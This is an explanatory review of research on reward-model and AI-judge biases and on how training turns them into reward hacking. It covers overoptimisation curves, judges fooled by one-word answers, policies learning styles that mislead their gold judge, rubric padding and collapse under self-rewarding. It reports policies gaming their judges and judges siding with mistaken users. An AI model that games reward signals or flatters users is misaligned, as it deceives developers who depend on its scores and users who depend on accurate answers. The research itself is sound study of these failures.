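A preference for length and formatting can lead a reward model to score a false answer above a correct one. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show two answers to a question about why leaves change colour. One is short and correct, while the other has bold text and several paragraphs and credits the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the invented explanation slightly higher.

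The researchers also split the response pairs in an existing benchmark by whether the better response had more or less of a feature. FsfairX picked the better response 93.2% of the time when it had more paragraphs than the other response, and 75.6% of the time when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% and 71.1%. The researchers did not edit these pairs, so the pairs in which the better response was plainer may also have been harder in other ways.

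### Order of presentation

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects judges' verdicts. They asked GPT-3.5 each question twice and had judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of the pairs, and the first Claude for only 23.8%. Claude picked whichever answer came first for 75.0% of the pairs. This was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A", because Claude's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers changed the names. The test was deliberately hard, since the two answers were often about equally good.

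The order in which responses are shown now affects the best judges much less. In *Reliability without Validity*, three Anthropic models from 2025 and 2026 had an average position bias of 0.020, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 0.004. Smaller models are still unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues put the worse response first, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reversed 45.8% of its correct verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels most of the effect but doubles the number of judgements needed.

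Reward models avoid this problem when they compare two responses, but the order of options inside a question can still affect them. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer from first to last in multiple-choice questions. This changed the accuracy of the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 by 24.3 percentage points on school mathematics, but made no difference on a broad set of reasoning tasks.

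### Confidence and authority

An admission of doubt can be useful, so Fein and colleagues proposed that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confidently wrong answer. They then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and checked whether reward models ranked them in this order.

None of the five reward models followed it consistently. Hedging a correct answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to beat a plain wrong answer. On school mathematics, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the hedged correct answer over the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one less than 1% of the time.

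The same Skywork model looks much better in JudgeBiasBench, where a confident tone reversed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts. Answer length may explain the difference, since a hedge takes up much of a one-sentence answer but little of a response of several paragraphs.

Citations can also sway AI judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a demanding test in which a language model adds invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and removes such signs of authority from correct ones. In the similar JudgeBiasBench test, signs of authority had little effect on the strongest judges. They reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 28.2% of GPT-3.5's.

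### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. To measure it in reward models, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own. They then added a wrong answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model preferred a response that agreed with that answer. Filtering the questions this way avoids mistaking errors the reward model would have made anyway for sycophancy.

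The table gives the results alongside those for padding and hedging.

| Reward model | Picks correct over wrong | Picks padded correct over wrong | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
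| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

Even the best model sided with a mistaken user almost a quarter of the time. The Allen Institute model did so on more than half of the questions, although it had answered all of them correctly without the user's suggestion. When the user was right, it agreed 99.6% of the time, so a test that used only correct suggestions would have made it look excellent.

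A judge has even less to check when a question asks for an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. On questions like this, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Reward models trained on preference data were closer to the human rate, which suggests that AI labellers could add sycophancy that the human labels didn't contain.

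### Text by the same or a related model

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's responses won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when humans were. The figure was 25% for the first Claude, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers considered the evidence inconclusive because the data were limited and they had no easy way to rewrite a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

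*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels saying who wrote a response can shift a judge's verdict in either direction.

Reward models may favour a familiar style even though they don't write responses. Fein and colleagues computed the probability of 4,800 responses under each of ten language models. For each model, they then subtracted the typical probability under the others. A high result means that a response reads more like that model's writing than like the others'.

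For each reward model, the correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks responses. This is weaker evidence than an edited pair would give, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better or worse answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's family slightly higher. If that holds generally, a developer who uses one family for both the policy and the reward model could get slightly inflated rewards.

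### Where the biases come from

Some of these biases come from the preference data. In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs with human labels on general questions, 59.6% of pairs labelled by votes on technical answers, and 63.1% of pairs that a language model had both generated and labelled.

A lean this small seems to produce correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 because length is much easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently a reward model predicted each training pair and found that it learned little from most of them. The longer response had won in most of the pairs it confidently got right, and the shorter one had won in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong. On general questions, the trained reward model was 61.5% accurate, not much better than the 55.7% from always choosing the longer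 response.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar pattern in the data behind several popular reward models. When only one response contained a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, however, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the added features (−0.12 on average), while the reward models' choices correlated positively (0.36). The annotators may have chosen responses with jargon because those responses were better in other ways, and the reward models then learned to favour the jargon itself.

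AI judges and reward models can also pick up these preferences from human labels. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which invented references and rich formatting swayed people as well as AI judges.

Biases can also affect a judge more when it can't check the substance. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't say, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only this careful, fluent reply approved it all three times. When the researchers also showed it the passages, the judge found the mistake.

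In a larger test by the same researchers, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source text and 78% to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 50%. Without the source text, the most expensive judge did far worse than the cheapest judge did with it, despite costing at least ten times as much.

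Judges can also fail on problems they are able to solve. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 wrong answers to simple mathematics problems, including some that it could solve when asked directly. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, apparently because the answers it was shown had misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3.

### Which biases do people share?

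People and AI judges share some biases to different degrees. Both favour lists, and Zheng and colleagues note that the order of the answers affects human decisions too. Models favour vague answers and unnecessary jargon more than people do, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs testing each. Training may rarely penalise vague statements because they are hard to prove wrong. Prompted judges such as GPT-4o also differed widely from people on vagueness and length.

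These comparisons cover only 100 pairs per feature and judges from 2025, and paid online workers made most of the human choices. A specialist might welcome technical terms that a general reader dislikes.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a bias that seems peculiar to AI. The researchers asked models to describe their own behaviour, then had AI judges and people rate samples of that behaviour. The AI judges' ratings agreed with the models' self-descriptions in a way that the human ratings didn't, and length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain the agreement. AI judges also seemed to judge wordiness largely by length. Their ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

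A bias that most AI judges share is harder to notice than a bias in only one, because the judges' agreement makes the result look more reliable.

### Are newer judges less biased?

The strongest models have improved a great deal on the best-known tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its 8-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 70.1% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, while the reward model with the best average in 2024 scored 46.6%. In JudgeBiasBench, the same Qwen version lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts on average, compared with 20.6% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size.

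Part of the improvement probably comes from judges checking substance better. *Reliability without Validity* measures how well judges identify the correct response to difficult questions, using agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.31 and its later GPT-5.4 scored 0.61, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88.

Progress has been uneven across models. The smallest Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Size alone doesn't solve the problem. Shinoda and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model that led another benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2025, and it scored 52.4% on the hard pairs. Judges trained specifically for evaluation often did worse on JudgeBiasBench than general-purpose models, and one of them, Prometheus, lost 42.4% of its correct verdicts.

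Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reveal these differences. Before any edits, an Allen Institute reward model and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 were almost equally accurate on JudgeBiasBench, at 83.1% and 83.0%. After the edits, the Allen Institute model lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts, about twice as many as the Skywork model.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. In these pairs, style favoured the response that people rejected. Four of the five reward models did worse than chance. The worst agreed with people only 20.3% of the time. A small Skywork-Reward-V2 model agreed 22.9% of the time, although it had the best score of the five on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

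## How does training turn small scoring errors into reward hacking?

A judge can be right about most responses and still be a poor target for training. Tests measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, but training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or the judge overrates them.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose that the responses to a prompt vary in quality and length, that the two are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The judge should score quality alone, but it also gives some credit for length:

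score = quality + 0.5 · length

This judge picks the better of two random responses about 85% of the time, making it more accurate than any reward model Lee and colleagues trained.

If we take 16 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages 1.97. Quality accounts for 1 of the 1.25 units of variance in the score, so on average it accounts for 80% of the winning score, or 1.58. The length bonus supplies the other 0.39. Because the bonus is half the length, the chosen response is on average 0.79 standard deviations longer than the mean.

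A perfect judge would have raised quality by 1.77, so the error makes the gain smaller, but quality still rises. Taking more samples would raise both quality and length further, in the same two-to-one ratio. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, expected quality rises by a fixed share of any rise in the score, so overoptimisation must have another cause.

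### What makes quality fall

One possible cause is a feature that does little harm in small amounts but a lot in large ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. The reward model learns to reward length without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers far longer than any in that data.

The example needs only a small change to show this. Call the first component substance instead of quality, and suppose that

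quality = substance − 0.5 · length²

Very short and very long responses now both lose quality. The judge's score is still substance plus half the length, and it still picks the better of two ordinary responses about 81% of the time.

The best policy under a KL penalty weights responses by e^(score/β), which raises average substance by 1/β and average length by 0.5/β. The table shows what happens as the developer weakens the penalty.

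| β | KL divergence | Rise in score | Average length | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.5 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5 | 2 | +2.0 |
| 0.125 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 5 | −2.5 |

Substance grows in proportion to 1/β, while the harm from length grows with the square of 1/β. The gain from substance is larger at first, but the harm later overtakes it. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score can't see when quality peaks.

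Another possible cause is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose a judge overrates one response in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that produces such responses 0.5% of the time raises its average score by 5, as much as in the third row of the table. Its KL divergence is only about 0.04, compared with 10 in that row, so the penalty does little to prevent this. The other 99.5% of its responses are no better than before.

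*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward have heavy tails, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model and without improving quality. When the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. A search for high-scoring text found a string so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence, while raising the reward by only a few hundredths of a point. But light tails aren't enough to keep training safe. The errors in the length example have light tails, yet quality still falls because the errors depend on length, which also affects quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably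 aren't independent of quality either.

### The overoptimisation curves

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know true quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

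The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold score, measured from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the result is worse than the starting policy. The altered length example also follows a curve of this form, with a = 1.26 and b = 0.2, so a single harmful feature is enough to produce it.

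For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2.5 corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt and d = 5 to about 200 billion. In this example, a developer might reach the peak but would never sample enough to lose the whole gain.

With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until d is about 55. But the fitted coefficients differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain in score, so the later peak doesn't make it safer. The two methods behave much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

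Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data made the decline gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

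Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too, because the score itself measures the wrong thing, so testing it on fresh prompts with the same judge won't reveal the problem.

The experiment also leaves out annotators' own mistakes, because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. When the labels come from people, a policy can exploit those mistakes as well as the reward model's errors in copying the labels.

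### What later experiments confirmed and changed

In 2022, Anthropic used a check that needs no gold model. As Lambert describes, its researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored it with both. A gap between the scores reveals errors specific to the first model, but not a bias that runs through the whole dataset, because both models would learn it.

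*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods such as DPO also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model. The researchers used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

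*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious problem for this kind of test. It repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language models as judges. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

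Policies trained with judges that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern of a rising training reward and a gold score that eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned a style that misled the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. This happened even though the judge's instructions included a rule against trying to manipulate the score. The same style also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence of quality only if the policy hasn't learned to fool the gold judge as well.

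### Human and simulated labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared overoptimisation under human and AI labels in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained reward models on three kinds of label: choices by crowdworkers, by a single GPT-4 prompt, and by a pool of 13 simulated annotators. The pool used different models and prompts, and the researchers reversed 25% of its choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

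With human labels and human raters, the win rate against an older OpenAI model at first rose with the reward model's score, the proxy measure, and then fell. The pattern was the same with noisy simulated labels and simulated annotators as judges. With the single GPT-4 labeller, the win rate didn't decline, but the same GPT-4 prompt also judged the results, so GPT-4's continued preference for the responses doesn't rule out a decline in human approval.

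Human raters compared selected policies from all three groups. The SFT model won 44% of its comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55% with human labels and 50% with GPT-4's. The policy trained on noisy simulated labels won 43%. The human labels' lead over GPT-4's is about twice the margin of sampling error, but it may partly reflect the raters' tastes, since the crowdworkers who rated the policies also supplied the human training labels. Even so, this result is less favourable to AI labels than the tie Lee and colleagues found.

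Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels cause some of the overoptimisation by making the reward model worse. The rule that independent noise can't make quality fall applies to noise in the score, whereas a mistaken label changes what the reward model learns. After training, the resulting error is the same each time the reward model scores a similar response, so a policy can exploit it as it would a bias. Each reward model was trained on only about 10,000 pairs, so some of the labelling mistakes may not have cancelled out.

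### Rewards for empty answers

Some failures are much cruder. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on problems with known answers. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

In one run, the policy stopped solving the problems, and KL divergence rose sharply at the same time. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept rewarding them, although they contained no answer to compare with the reference. Reading the responses was therefore enough to show that the judge's verdicts, which served as the proxy measure, were wrong.

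The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a blank space and a single colon, to a range of judges as answers to problems from five collections. The table compares how often, on average, each judge accepted these strings with how well it judged normal responses. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and VerifyBench tests judges that compare responses with reference answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty answers accepted |
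|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 94.2% | 14.6% |

Qwen2.5-72B would look like an excellent judge on the first two measures. Those measures test it on normal attempts at a solution, and a judge that grades these accurately can still accept a response containing only a colon. Training can find that failure by trial and error. On school mathematics, the judge accepted the one-word response "Solution" 90.5% of the time. A policy that honestly solved 60% of the problems would get more reward by writing that word instead, and reinforcement learning would need only a few lucky samples to start making it more common.

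The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one, so a more capable judge isn't always safer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, the larger model's error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps it had been solving the problem itself and checking its own solution against the reference.

This weakness is fairly easy to fix. The researchers trained new judges with 20,000 extra examples of bare opening sentences marked as wrong, and these judges accepted almost none of the ten strings. The judges in the table are also old now. But developers can add such examples only after someone notices the failure, and plausible wrong answers are harder to catch than the word "Solution".

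### Longer answers under rubric rewards

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to exploit rubrics, which might seem harder to exploit because the judge has to find specific things in the response. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They used that judge's rubric score as the proxy measure. For comparison, they had three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

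In training on medical questions with the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the score the weak judge gave kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 by the end of training.

The team also looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. Under the weak judge, all three newer models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. Under the stronger judge, they rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. Typical mistakes were giving full credit when a response met only half of a criterion, or crediting a claim the response never made.

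The medical responses also became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that their rubrics favored longer responses. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% covered errors and unwanted content, so an extra sentence could earn points and seldom lost any.

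A better judge doesn't solve this, because the rubric itself creates the incentive. When three newer models used a rubric to judge responses to medical questions, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness.

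The second result depends partly on the judges' instructions to mark down padding and pay special attention to false claims. The trained policy still scored higher on HealthBench, which also mostly rewards responses for what they include. No patients or doctors compared the responses, so it isn't clear whether the judges' verdict or the HealthBench score is closer to what a patient needs. The rise in false claims is harder to dismiss as a difference in preference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when a policy trained with rubrics is tested on a different kind of data from its training data, it also shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

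### Models that judge themselves

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy supplies its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every response that matched its most common answer. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. As a measure independent of the reward, they used accuracy on competition problems outside the training set.

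At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers, and its accuracy peaked at roughly twice its starting level. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. If all 32 responses give the same answer, each earns full reward, even when the answer is unrelated to the problem.

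Training can fail in a similar way when a model judges its own work. In *RLSR* (2025), the average reward that a Qwen model gave its own answers eventually diverged from the reward given by a formal checker, although the paper also reports tasks on which self-judging worked. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy rose early in training, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. Supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse in that experiment.

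In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts and found no gain in accuracy, even early on. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same data and algorithm but rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's verdicts did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

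The model was so inaccurate because Zhou made it answer without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points. A judge can accept at most 100% of answers, so a policy that is right 84% of the time can't have a gap of more than 16 points. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, which are also where it most needs to improve.

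### Why a fixed judge becomes less reliable

A judge's accuracy depends on the responses it judges, and training changes those responses. In the first length example, the judge picked the better of two responses 85% of the time. If training halves the spread in quality but leaves the spread in length unchanged, the same judge is right only 75% of the time. If the spread in quality halves again, its accuracy falls to 65%. Once a policy has stopped making obvious mistakes, its responses differ less in quality, so irrelevant features decide more of the verdicts.

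The policy can also learn to produce responses unlike any in the judge's tests. In the fourth row of the earlier table, the average response is longer than all but about one in 30,000 of the original responses, so a test set of a few thousand of them would probably contain none that long. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this a gap between measurement and optimisation.

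Zhou provides the clearest evidence that the responses can change enough to fool a fixed judge. Zhou had the original judge score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The number of wrong answers had barely changed and the judge was the same, so the new mistakes must have been more convincing. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93%.

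Other judges that weren't used in training were also more likely to accept the new mistakes. On the full test set, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for Google's Gemma. The accepted mistakes were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the change.

This makes it hard to choose a judge by its test results. After Liu and colleagues trained their Qwen3 judges, those that reasoned agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than those that didn't, but the two kinds of judge produced very different policies.

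One response is to retrain the reward model on new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning formula that dividing training into k equal stages, with an updated reward model in each, raises the true reward by b · d · log k. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, four stages would raise it from 5.4 to 8.2. They did not test this, and the estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage.

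New labels also help only if the labeller can judge the new responses. Retraining keeps the reward model up to date, but if an AI labeller accepts the policy's latest mistakes as correct, each new version of the reward model will learn to do the same.

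## Do higher benchmark scores predict a better model?

Before training a policy, developers choose a reward model partly by how often it picks the better response in labelled pairs. After training, they often have an AI judge compare the new policy's responses with another model's. Both benchmarks can mislead, because an accurate reward model may produce a poor policy, and people may dislike a policy that an AI judge prefers.

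### How RewardBench scores a reward model

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, often with a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. The reward model scores the two responses separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing would get about 50% of items right.

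The main set has 2,985 items covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section draws on older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others. The best open model in the paper, ArmoRM, scored 96.9 on chat, 76.8 on harder chat, 92.2 on safety, 97.3 on reasoning and 74.3 on the older data, for a weighted average of 89.0.

Only the order of the two scores counts, so a model that scores the right response 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 higher. The responses are also fixed, and most come from models other than the policy a developer wants to train.

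*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. Scores on the benchmarks generally rose together, but among models that scored from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, a higher score did not consistently come with better results elsewhere. One 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 on RewardBench and averaged 67.0 on the six newer benchmarks for which the paper lists individual scores. The paper's smallest new model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2 on RewardBench but averaged 68.6 on the same six.

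Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores may reflect one successful recipe more than broad progress. These results compare benchmarks only with each other, and researchers have to train policies to find out whether a benchmark predicts training results.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine popular reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. For each reward model, they paired its top-ranked response to each prompt, as the winner, with a lower-ranked one, as the loser. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena without revealing their names. Users cast 12,190 votes in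 six days.

The best policy had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, so users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, though by less than the margin of error. The lowest-scoring policy was trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these results, so the benchmark didn't help in choosing among the nine reward models. All nine were strong performers, and a bad reward model might still have done worse.

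The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did better. It combines 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 models with tests that have checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and code. Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, and the overall correlation reached 0.77. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

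With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is consistent with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best measure may look good partly by luck. DPO trained each policy on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy had less chance to find a reward model's errors than it would have had with reinforcement learning.

### RewardBench 2 and the importance of lineage

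*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. In most of its sections, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

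A new section covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers' scores should be larger than the gaps among the correct answers' scores. Otherwise, training might teach the policy to say "red" every time.

The researchers first tested 113 reward models with best-of-n. For each prompt, the reward model chose one of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The chosen responses' scores, averaged over seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

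They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the results by how well the reward model matched the Tulu model and the training prompts. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After reinforcement learning |
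|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately poor (3 models) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompts (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct-based (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified the very poor reward models, but among the nine well-matched ones, a 19-point gap in scores made almost no difference to the trained policy. The highest-scoring reward models were also the best at picking from 16 responses, but they barely improved the policy in training. The top scorer, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points.

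The mismatch was fairly small. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in their post-training. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

Part of the reason may be how far each method moves the policy. Choosing the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 from the starting policy, so the reward model scores only responses that the starting policy already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

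### Why equally accurate reward models can train different policies

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes affect training far more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy in which learning about one response doesn't affect the others. At each moment, training pushes a response up or down by

its probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

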